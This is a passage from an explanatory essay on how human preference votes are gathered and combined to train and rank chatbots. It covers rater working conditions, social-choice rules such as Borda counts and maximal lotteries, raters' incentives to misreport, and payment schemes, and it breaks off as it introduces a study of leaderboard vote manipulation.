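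Guidelines also caused problems. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said workers were expected to be 97% accurate, based on documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers they had to rate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024, Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who follows that advice on a medical answer may judge its writing instead of its accuracy.

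Some of the pressure on raters comes from the large companies that buy their work. Silva, writing for the research group SOMO, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work, and that the large companies influence working conditions through prices and tight deadlines. One worker in the American survey recalled that a manager of Google rating projects warned staff they would lose their jobs unless they worked faster, because the contractor had not yet secured the project. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. In April 2025, employees of one of these contractors, GlobalLogic, published a letter demanding fairer pay and job security.

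This is fairly good evidence that many annotators work under short time limits and unclear rules, but it doesn't show how common these conditions are across the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity both campaign on these issues, and they recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. Their respondents also included search raters, writers and content moderators, as well as people who compare chatbot answers.

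Workers said they lacked the time to be accurate, and they are in a position to know. But the survey didn't measure the accuracy of their work, so the effect on the quality of ratings is an inference. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, but these estimates can't show how much comes from haste and how much from hard questions. A company could test whether lack of time makes ratings less accurate by giving randomly chosen raters twice as long and checking whether they catch more planted errors than other raters.

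### When raters ask a chatbot

A rater's fastest way to look careful may be to let a chatbot choose. In the table, a rater who does this in one minute and fails gold questions as rarely as a careful person earns $45 an hour, even with a $25 penalty. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a gold question can measure only whether the answer is right, not who produced it.

The evidence on how often crowdworkers use language models to do their work comes from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed such use. The figure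 was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer it.

These rates may not hold for preference ratings. A click takes less effort than a paragraph, so raters have less to gain by handing it to an AI, though reading two long answers is still slow. Cheating is also harder to spot. The researchers who noticed AI use most often recognized it by the writing style or by unusually fast work, but a click has no writing style, and a rater can wait a few minutes before making it.

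A company that ranks raters by how often they agree with trusted humans might place someone who copies a chatbot above someone who does the work honestly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers labeled texts on a page that blocked copying and pasting and included checks for bots. Their labels matched those of human coders less often than language models' labels did. The task was text labeling, so the result may not hold for preferences.

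If raters used a chatbot to make their choices, the company would be paying them for a model's preferences instead of their own. The company might not mind on questions of fact, if the chatbot was right. But if a rater asks a chatbot whether a condolence letter sounds sincere and submits its answer, the company doesn't learn how the letter sounds to the rater.

### Yupp's attempt to pay users

Yupp tried to combine the knowledge users have of their own questions with the pay annotators receive. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto and offered more than 500 models. Users saw two or more answers to each prompt and earned credits by saying which they preferred and why. They could spend credits on further use of the models or exchange them for cryptocurrency or ordinary money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized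 AI evaluation platform* (2025), better feedback earned more credits.

In *Investing in Yupp*, the investor a16z crypto argued that blockchains would make it easier to reward users and could assure model builders of the data's quality and origin. A tamper-proof record can show where a vote came from, but not whether the person who cast it read the answers. People who come for an answer have some reason to read it, but those who come for the credits have a reason to type any prompt that produces a comparison and choose quickly. Paying more for better feedback could correct this, but Yupp would have needed to recognize better feedback when only the user knew what they wanted. Liu and colleagues and Cai and Li were trying to solve the same problem.

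Yupp's chief executive, Pankaj Gupta, accepted that one user's feedback might be unreliable but said that combining data from millions of users creates a powerful signal. Combining votes cancels out random clicks, but not a shortcut that many users take for the same reason, such as picking the longer answer without reading it.

Yupp reported 1.3 million users and was collecting millions of preferences a month, but on 31 March 2026 it announced that it was closing. In *Paid to use AI*, an article for the startup newsletter Failory, Nico attributes the failure mainly to weak demand. AI companies were spending more on specialists, including people with PhDs, and less on the opinions of ordinary users, while interest was moving from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks. Several AI companies had been paying for Yupp's data, so some buyers did value it. We can infer little from the closure about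 how carefully Yupp's users voted.

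## What happens to disagreement when votes become one ranking?

Raters who read every answer carefully will still disagree, because people want different things from a chatbot. A ranking combines their conflicting votes into a single order, and the counting method can determine which version comes first.

### How much raters disagree

If OpenAI's contractors had split in the same proportion on every comparison, their 73% agreement rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. More likely, they were almost unanimous on many comparisons and closely divided on others. An agreement rate can't distinguish differences of taste from carelessness, and it doesn't show who disagrees with whom, which researchers can't learn without some information about the raters.

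PRISM was an early attempt to find out, and its organizers recruited people from a balance of backgrounds. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, call it the most diverse public dataset of its kind before their own. But they found that its answers, from 21 language models, tended to reflect similar values. Participants often couldn't vote for the kind of answer they would have liked best, because no model had written one.

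Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured this gap with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers chose three of the answers to differ in their values, ranging either from secular to traditional or from individual autonomy to economic and physical security. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might want an answer that draws on their faith or a purely secular one.

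In every country, people's choices clustered around the middle of both scales, but many people preferred each of the four combinations of values. The researchers then gave 21 models the same prompts. The English answers leaned toward secular values and autonomy, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used that method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

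A vote between similar versions can therefore hide disagreement. Candidates from one training project probably resemble each other at least as much as models from different companies do, so a large minority may dislike something all the candidates share, and the vote wouldn't show it. The survey doesn't show how often such differences matter in ordinary use, because the researchers chose answers that would reveal them.

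Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, tested whether groups also rank real models differently. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and they built a ranking of 28 models, called HUMAINE, from the votes of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once.

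Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in the older groups and overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model.

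Some of this movement is noise. Each of the 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared in about 130 to 190 of them. With only that data, each model's score would have a standard error of 25 to 30 points. Petrova and colleagues reduced the error by using a statistical model that shares information between groups, but many of the lower-ranked models were still too close to separate. Noise should affect age, politics and ethnicity about equally, though, so the larger shift with age is probably real.

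The order also depended on what participants judged. Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked to choose an overall winner. Their overall votes therefore probably contain little information about safety.

Arena doesn't publish its voters' ages, but its data include the language of each prompt. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grouped the votes by language and calculated how often two randomly chosen groups would favor opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, this would happen 42% to 47% of the time. Two equally good models would produce a similar figure by chance, so it isn't strong evidence alone. A clearer example is Gemini 2.0 Flash,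 which did substantially better against Opus 4 Thinking among people writing in languages other than English, although Opus was stronger overall.

### Five raters and three versions

Suppose five raters rank three versions, A, B and C, from best to worst. Two rank them A, C, B, and the other three rank them B, A, C. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use this pattern, with colors in place of versions, to argue that RLHF can override a majority.

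Three of the five raters prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count produces a different result. Each rater gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last:

A: 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7

B: 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6

C: 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2

A wins because nobody ranks it last, while two raters put B last.

Pairwise comparisons give the same order. If each of the five raters judges each pair once, A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, B wins 6 and C wins 2. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model puts A 53 points above B and B 216 points above C. Those scores imply that A should beat B 58% of the time, but B won 60% of their direct comparisons. The model gives A a single score, so A's 5–0 record against C raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, including B.

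Removing C leaves only B's 3–2 win over A as evidence, which puts B 70 points ahead. This reverses the order of A and B, although no rater has changed their mind about either.

This could easily happen in an ordinary release decision. If A and B are the finalists and C is an early checkpoint left in the test, a developer who goes by the overall scores will release A, while one who compares the finalists directly will release B.

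### How near-copies change the order

B's developer could also take first place by entering another version. If they add B2, a slightly worse copy that every rater places just below B, the Borda scores become 11 for B, 9 for A, 6 for B2 and 4 for C. B gains five points because all five raters place it above the copy, while A gains only two. If raters couldn't tell the copies apart and split their votes evenly, one copy wouldn't be enough to put B first, but three would.

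Adding a slightly worse copy of C widens A's lead over B from one point to three, because A beats each copy of C 5–0, while B beats each only 3–2.

Khalaf and colleagues point out that a developer can easily crowd a leaderboard with closely related checkpoints. A developer can do this without intending to manipulate the ranking, since companies release minor variants for ordinary commercial reasons. A leaderboard can limit the effect by retiring older variants, as Arena's rules allow, or by giving each family of models a fixed share of the contests.

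A similar problem arises inside RLHF, where the options are answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. The number of paraphrases in the training data can then affect the reward for every answer, even though it reflects the model's habits more than anyone's preferences. The paper describes a method by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones. Under certain conditions, adding a near-copy then barely changes the rewards for other answers. But someone still has to decide how to measure similarity, since two answers about a medicine could differ only in the dose and still need very different rewards.

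### Why the Bradley–Terry order follows the Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count put the five raters' versions in the same order because of a general mathematical result. Halpern and colleagues trace its mathematics to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF in 2024.

The best-fitting scores make each version's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. If the prediction for A were too low, raising A's score would improve the fit. In the example, the fitted model predicts that A will beat B 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The average is 70%, which matches A's 7 wins out of 10.

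Raising a version's score increases its predicted chance of beating every opponent, so a version with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. When every version meets every opponent equally often, ranking versions by average win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

The match is exact only if all versions face the same mix of opponents, the developer has enough comparisons to know the true win rates, and each score can move independently. A leaderboard can come close to meeting these conditions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls Arena's scoring effectively equivalent to the Borda count.

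A reward model departs further from the Borda count, because one neural network scores every answer and changing its weights to fit one comparison affects the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, which the Borda count cannot do.

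When RLHF then trains the main model on the reward, in the idealized case an answer with a higher Borda score gets a larger proportional increase in probability. It may still be rare if the starting model hardly ever gave it.

Some developers reduce each set of votes to the majority's choice before training, which changes the rule that turns votes into a ranking. B wins two majority contests in the example, A wins one and C wins none, so a reward model trained on the majority labels would put B first. The winner in this example therefore depends on whether the developer keeps every vote or only the majority's choice.

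Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the majority's favorite should win. The case for A is that a default has to serve everybody, and A is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable options over divisive ones, and that critics say this rewards blandness. Which view is right depends on the product. An option that 40% of users rank last is a poor choice for a general assistant, but it may be fine for a writing tool whose users can easily pick another model.

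### When majorities go in circles

Sometimes no version beats all the others. Suppose one of the three raters who ranked B first changes their order to C first, B second and A last. B still beats A by 3–2, and A still beats C, now by 4–1, but C now beats B by 3–2. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three options form a cycle, each beating the next in two-thirds of comparisons. On the chess scale, a two-thirds win rate corresponds to a lead of 120 points, so the first option would have to be 120 points above the second, the second 120 above the third, and the third 120 above the first. The model will still produce scores, and a developer who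 looks only at those won't see the cycle. For the five raters, the model ranks A first, B second and C third, which goes against the majority on two of the three pairs.

Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by a team led by Liu (not the team that studied raters' pay). Liu's team found that, under general preferences, the chance of a Condorcet cycle somewhere in the data approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of raters grows. But with only three options and every ranking equally likely, the chance levels off at about 9% however many people vote, so the near-certainty presumably also depends on the enormous number of answers a language model can give.

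A cycle in the data need not affect which model wins. When Khalaf and colleagues pooled Arena's votes, they found that no other model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in direct comparisons, so any cycles were among the models ranked below it. Cycles are more likely to matter when several finalists are close and each is better at something different.

Xiao and colleagues (2025) defend RLHF against the charge that it ignores majorities. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of the result, RLHF respects majority preferences and chooses the Condorcet winner if only one rater judges each pair. Developers often collect data this way because a second rating doubles the cost of each pair.

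But when only one person votes on a pair, that person's choice is automatically the majority. Suppose a developer picks one of the original five raters at random for each of the three pairs. B wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, A wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the three votes form a cycle 24% of the time. The trained model may match every recorded vote and still favor A, although most of the five raters prefer B. So this defense of RLHF seems to apply to the labels a developer happens to collect, and gives little assurance about the preferences of the people who will use the model.

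### What the wrong choice can cost

Whether A or B is the better default depends on how strongly the raters prefer one to the other. Suppose each person's benefit from a version runs from 0 to 1. The three who prefer B might get 1 from it and 0.9 from A, while the other two get 1 from A and 0 from B. A's average benefit is then 0.94 and B's is 0.6.

Alternatively, the three might get 1 from B and 0.1 from A, while the other two get 0.3 from A and nothing from B. A's average falls to 0.18, and B's is still 0.6. If people always vote for what they like more, both situations produce the same votes. A developer who releases A makes the right choice in the first situation but loses more than two-thirds of the achievable benefit in the second.

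Distortion measures the worst loss of this kind. Gölz and colleagues define it as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of what a rule chooses, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They assume that each rater's choices contain some randomness, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (benefit of x − benefit of y)))

Here β measures how closely choices follow benefits. With β at 5, a rater picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time. Those less consistent choices are useful because they show that the preference is weak.

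If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Share of the best average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more consistent, because when people always choose the option they like more, however slightly, their votes no longer show how strongly they feel.

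Gölz and colleagues proved that an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower limit. Nash learning skips the single reward score and trains a model whose answers raters will prefer at least half the time against any rival.

Choosing the option with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a worst-case distortion of at least about β for large β, which is twice the limit, and it may grow as fast as β². RLHF also has to keep the trained model close to its starting point, and with that restriction its worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. It can even have no upper bound, depending on how the developer picks the pairs that raters compare.

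In 2026, Nika Haghtalab, one of the same researchers, co-wrote a reply defending RLHF, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues). It traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. If the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The loss increases with the mismatch but, according to a plain-language summary of the paper, stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

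The reply convincingly answers the most alarming result and suggests a remedy, which is that a developer can collect fresh comparisons of answers from the model it is about to train instead of reusing old ones. But some loss remains even with this fresh data, because a single comparison from each rater reveals too little about their preferences.

Choosing among finished versions involves no starting model, so the exponential result doesn't apply. The relevant figures are the limit in the table and the higher bounds for the Bradley–Terry score. Both are for worst-case populations of raters, and real groups may be much easier to satisfy.

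### Releasing a mixture

One response to a close or circular vote is to release more than one version. A maximal lottery gives each version a probability, chosen so that no rival is expected to win more than half its comparisons against the mixture. A developer can calculate these probabilities from the pairwise win rates. Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that Nash learning optimizes for the same kind of mixture, over answers instead of versions.

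| Rule | Original five raters | Without C | After one rater changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count or Bradley–Terry | A | B | A |
| Condorcet winner | B | B | None |
| Maximal lottery | B | B | B 60%, A 20%, C 20% |

In the last column, B gets the largest share because the only version that beats it, C, loses heavily to A. If the developer enters an exact copy of a version, the two split its probability and the other versions keep theirs. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still change the result.

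A maximal lottery isn't always a compromise. When B beats both rivals by 3–2, it gets 100% of the probability, and the two raters who put it last get their last choice. The lottery can also be unstable. When one rater changed their mind, B's probability fell from 100% to 60%. In real data, a small change in the mix of raters can have the same effect.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust lottery," which maximizes the win rate in the group it serves worst. When they divided Arena's votes by language, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, the worst-served group did better under the robust lottery and the best-served groups did slightly worse.

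Either kind of lottery would be awkward as a default product. A company would have to test and maintain every version in the mixture, and a user could get a different personality in each conversation. Assigning each user to one version would prevent those changes, but the random draw would permanently give some people a version they dislike. A lottery is more useful as a diagnostic, because it gives one version all the probability only when no other version beats it. When several versions share the probability, the company knows that its raters haven't agreed on a single winner.

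### Giving groups their proper weight

HUMAINE adjusts its overall scores to match census data, which prevents a group from having extra influence just because more of its members took part. The adjustment corrects the sample but can't settle a disagreement. Suppose the two raters who prefer A are over 55 and the other three are younger. If half the product's users are over 55, each age group gets half the weight, and B's win over A becomes a tie. Giving the older group any more weight makes A the Condorcet winner.

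The company therefore has to decide whom the vote should represent. Matching voters to a national census suits a public ranking, but a product's users may be much younger than the population. Counting every vote equally favors the people who use the product most. These choices affect which model wins, so the company should make them before it sees the results.

A company could also limit how badly any group does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximize average benefit while keeping the harm to each person or group within a bound. The method assumes that a person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Such a limit can greatly reduce the average benefit. If the company requires every group to benefit, it has to reject B in both earlier situations, even though B's average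 is more than three times A's in one of them.

Anonymous votes aren't enough to apply such a rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, we can't tell whether raters are all indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some assumptions, two linked comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. A company that already pays people to make hundreds of comparisons could make this improvement at little cost by keeping each person's answers together.

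### Different versions for different people

If a company can tell its users apart, it can give A to the two who prefer it and B to the other three, so everyone gets their first choice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculate how much this can help. If two types of user are equally common, and each gets a benefit of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other type's, any single default or fixed mixture produces an average benefit of 0.5. Giving each type its preferred answer raises the average to 1.

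Their method learns one model that responds differently to members of different groups, such as people over 55 or people who write in Portuguese. The groups may overlap. For every group at once, the method matches the best distortion that Gölz and colleagues showed is possible for a whole population, and its distortion is close to 1 in groups whose members share a favorite.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group got about 93% of the benefit of its best single option (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under ordinary Nash learning (1.28). People's tastes in coffee may be easier to predict from group membership than their tastes in answers. Brodkey and colleagues also ran a test with six answers to one question, but a language model supplied those ratings.

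Group membership helps only if it predicts what people want. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country, so a separate version for each country would leave much of the disagreement in place. HUMAINE suggests that age may be more useful. Small groups also require many more raters. To measure the preferences of a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as those of the whole population, a company needs about 100 times as many raters overall.

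Learning from each user's own choices avoids crude categories but takes time. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Someone who always prefers agreement would get a version that agrees with them more.

Even a company with many personalized versions needs a default for people it knows nothing about. If users can easily switch, A is a sensible default in the five-rater example, because nobody ranks it last and the three who prefer B can switch to B. If most people will never change the setting, the company needs to find out how much those three would lose with A and how much the other two would lose with B. Asking raters to rate how strongly they prefer one version to the other would provide some evidence, although they may not all use the scale the same way.

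## Can raters gain by misreporting what they prefer?

Raters who know that strong preferences count for more have an obvious reason to exaggerate. But even a plain ranking, with no question about strength, can reward a false answer. In the five-rater example, the Borda count put A ahead of B by 7 points to 6. Suppose two of B's three supporters falsely rank A last, behind C:

A: 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 5

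B: 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6

C: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 4

B wins, so both of them get their first choice instead of their second. If only one had lied, A and B would have tied at 6.

In pairwise comparisons, both false votes are in the contest between A and C, which doesn't include B. They reduce A's record against C from 5–0 to 3–2, and B overtakes A on total wins.

The tactic can backfire. Suppose all three of B's supporters rank A last, and A's two supporters, who prefer C to B, expect this and rank C first. The scores are then C 7, B 6 and A 2, and the developer releases C, which all five raters like less than A.

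### Who has a reason to misreport

To gain from lying, B's supporters had to recognize the versions, know how the developer counts votes, and guess that A was B's main rival. They also had to care which version won, and two of them had to lie.

Anonymous annotators paid by the hour rarely meet any of these conditions. They see two unlabeled answers, may never use the finished model, and cast one vote among thousands. They can also lose money if they misreport their preference on a gold question.

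Lying is more likely to benefit a rater on a panel of five in-house testers, where each person has a fifth of the votes and may know which team built which candidate. A group can also coordinate its votes. Suppose 300 people vote for B, whatever they think of its answers, in a test with 9,500 votes. If everyone else splits evenly, B gets 51.6%, which looks like a lead of about 11 rating points. Political questions give raters a motive to lie, because a rater may care more about what the model tells everyone else than about the answer they see. Someone who privately prefers a balanced answer might choose a partisan one to pull the model toward their side.

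When raters choose between only two versions, those who want the version they like best to win have no reason to misreport, because voting for the other one can only help it win. A developer could therefore hold a final vote between two finalists, provided the same raters didn't choose the finalists. Raters could still misreport if they want the version they like less to win for another reason, such as a bet.

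### Training that resists exaggeration

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who try to steer a model during training. In their setting, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. A rater's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the model with the highest average benefit. Raters can misreport by choosing answers as though their weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

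One of their examples has two raters and two features. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer X scores 0.5 on both, while answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, X has a total benefit of 1 and Y has 0.75, so the model learns to give X.

The first rater can gain by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. X's apparent total then falls to 0.5 while Y's stays at 0.75, so the model learns to give Y. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

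Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for learning from raters who disagree aren't strategyproof, meaning a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. With one of the methods, a single dishonest rater can wipe out almost all the achievable benefit in the worst case. Their example is a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates the importance of a feature that nobody really cares about. A real rater would struggle to do this, because they would need to know which features the developer uses and how the other raters' choices combine.

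A strategyproof training method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting, may produce a much lower average benefit than other methods could. Under a classic theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues used this theorem to show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method with k raters delivers at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is 20% with five raters and 1% with 100.

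A compromise is to use a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights separately and then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. Because the developer can only estimate the weights, the method uses a range of plausible medians and picks the model with the highest worst-case score across that range.

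The most a rater can gain by lying is then proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling n halves this limit. The limit is also lower when each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of ways the model might behave, since a lie could push the model anywhere in that range.

This guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers more detailed without making them longer. This is often impossible with real answers.

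The method also costs some quality. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of coverage, the average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second, unless each rater also makes more comparisons. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons increases eightfold.

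The first term also relies on the median being close to the average. Suppose two in five raters badly need answers that work with a screen reader and the rest don't care. The median weight on that feature is zero, so the model ignores it. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far any weight lies above it, but that also prevents it from reflecting how strong a real need is.

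### Letting a random rater decide

A random dictatorship is a simpler strategyproof rule. The developer draws one rater at random and follows that rater's reported preference. Lying can't help, because the chosen rater gets what they asked for and the other raters' reports have no effect.

In the five-rater example, this rule picks B 60% of the time and A 40%. In the first of the earlier situations, B's supporters like A almost as much as B, and the rule's expected average benefit is 0.74, compared with 0.94 for always choosing A. In the second, even A's supporters get little from A, so its average benefit is only 0.18. The rule's expected average is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.43, compared with 0.6 for always choosing B.

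The developer could also draw a new rater for every prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can match the average benefits of doing this, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by varying its answers in the right proportions.

They also proved that ordinary RLHF can behave like a random dictatorship. The proof requires that raters choose consistently, that the training prompts match those users send, that each rater supplies a fixed share of the votes on every prompt, and that benefits are weighted sums of known features.

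Raters can't gain by exaggerating if a model gives each answer in proportion to its support, but they have an incentive to exaggerate when a developer uses the scores to pick one winning version. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that training methods are open to manipulation, because the incentive depends largely on how the developer uses the votes.

In the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose nearly all the achievable benefit. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, because the randomly chosen person will usually come from the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers. In those datasets, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible benefit. Still, some of the 2,387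 annotators in Community Alignment, the source of the AI answers, would have been worse off under the rule than with a model that chose between answers at random.

### Charging for influence

A developer could instead make people pay for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several payment schemes, including one that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 for groups that want different things from the same model. These schemes often build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their participation causes others.

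Suppose two departments of a company share a model, and the company must choose between versions A and B. The first department would get $2,700 of benefit from A and $3,000 from B. The second would get $2,000 from A and nothing from B. If both report honestly, A's total is $4,700 and B's is $3,000, so the company chooses A. The second department pays $300 because, without it, the company would have chosen B, which is worth $300 more to the first department.

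The first department could get B by exaggerating, but it would gain only $300 and owe $2,000, the amount the second department would lose. It therefore does best by reporting honestly. The reports also show how strongly each side feels, which ordinary votes can't.

Charging raters for influence over a model might suit a few business customers who share the model and can put a price on what it does for them. It doesn't suit paid annotators, who work to earn money and won't pay to change a model they may never use. Charging ordinary users would give more influence to people with more money. Groups can also coordinate their reports to reduce what they pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, which seems right for most preference data.

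Hao and Duan's scheme, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe, rewards raters who prove more accurate by giving them more weight over time instead of money. That makes sense when raters are estimating the same thing, but on a question of taste an honest rater can still differ from everyone else.

### Paying for informative answers

Raters who don't care which model wins may still misreport to protect their pay, for example by choosing the response they expect their colleagues to choose. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to prevent this without an answer key. It pays raters according to how well their reports help predict another rater's.

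Suppose 70% of raters prefer the first of two answers and 30% prefer the second. People with the same taste tend to resemble each other in other ways, so a rater who prefers the second answer has a 40% chance that a randomly chosen colleague does too. If the company pays $1 whenever the two raters report the same preference, and the colleague reports truthfully, this rater expects 40 cents for telling the truth and 60 cents for lying.

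A simple version of peer prediction pays more for matching on a less common answer. If the company divides the $1 by the answer's usual share, a match on the first answer pays $1.43 and a match on the second pays $3.33. Honesty then pays better for everyone, as long as colleagues are honest too:

| Rater really prefers | Flat pay, honest | Flat pay, lying | Adjusted pay, honest | Adjusted pay, lying |
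|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | $0.74 | $0.26 | $1.06 | $0.86 |
| Second answer | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.33 | $0.86 |

The company has to know the usual shares in advance. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes this requirement by asking raters to predict how others will vote. It rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted. If raters predict that 25% will choose the second answer and 40% do, everyone who chose it earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while those who chose the first earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

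The method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers the second answer will think it is more popular than other people think it is, and so will expect to score better by choosing it.

Both methods need several people to judge the same pair, but developers often collect only one judgment. Bayesian truth serum also needs a prediction with every vote, and its guarantee assumes many raters with the same background beliefs about how tastes vary. Most annotators would find the payment formula hard to follow, and many already say their employers' standards are unclear.

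Raters can also earn money by coordinating their answers. In the example, raters who all agreed to choose the second answer would earn $3.33 each until the company noticed. They could even coordinate without talking, because if everyone picks the longer answer, length predicts a colleague's vote better than quality does. These payment schemes therefore help most against isolated raters who guess or try to fit in. They do little to deter a campaigner who would gladly give up a few dollars to change the model.

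### How many votes it takes to move a public ranking

Most voters on a public leaderboard have little to gain from lying, but a high rank can bring a developer customers and investors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the model rankings on Chatbot Arena. They worked with the site's developers and ran their tests offline, using past votes and no defenses against manipulation.

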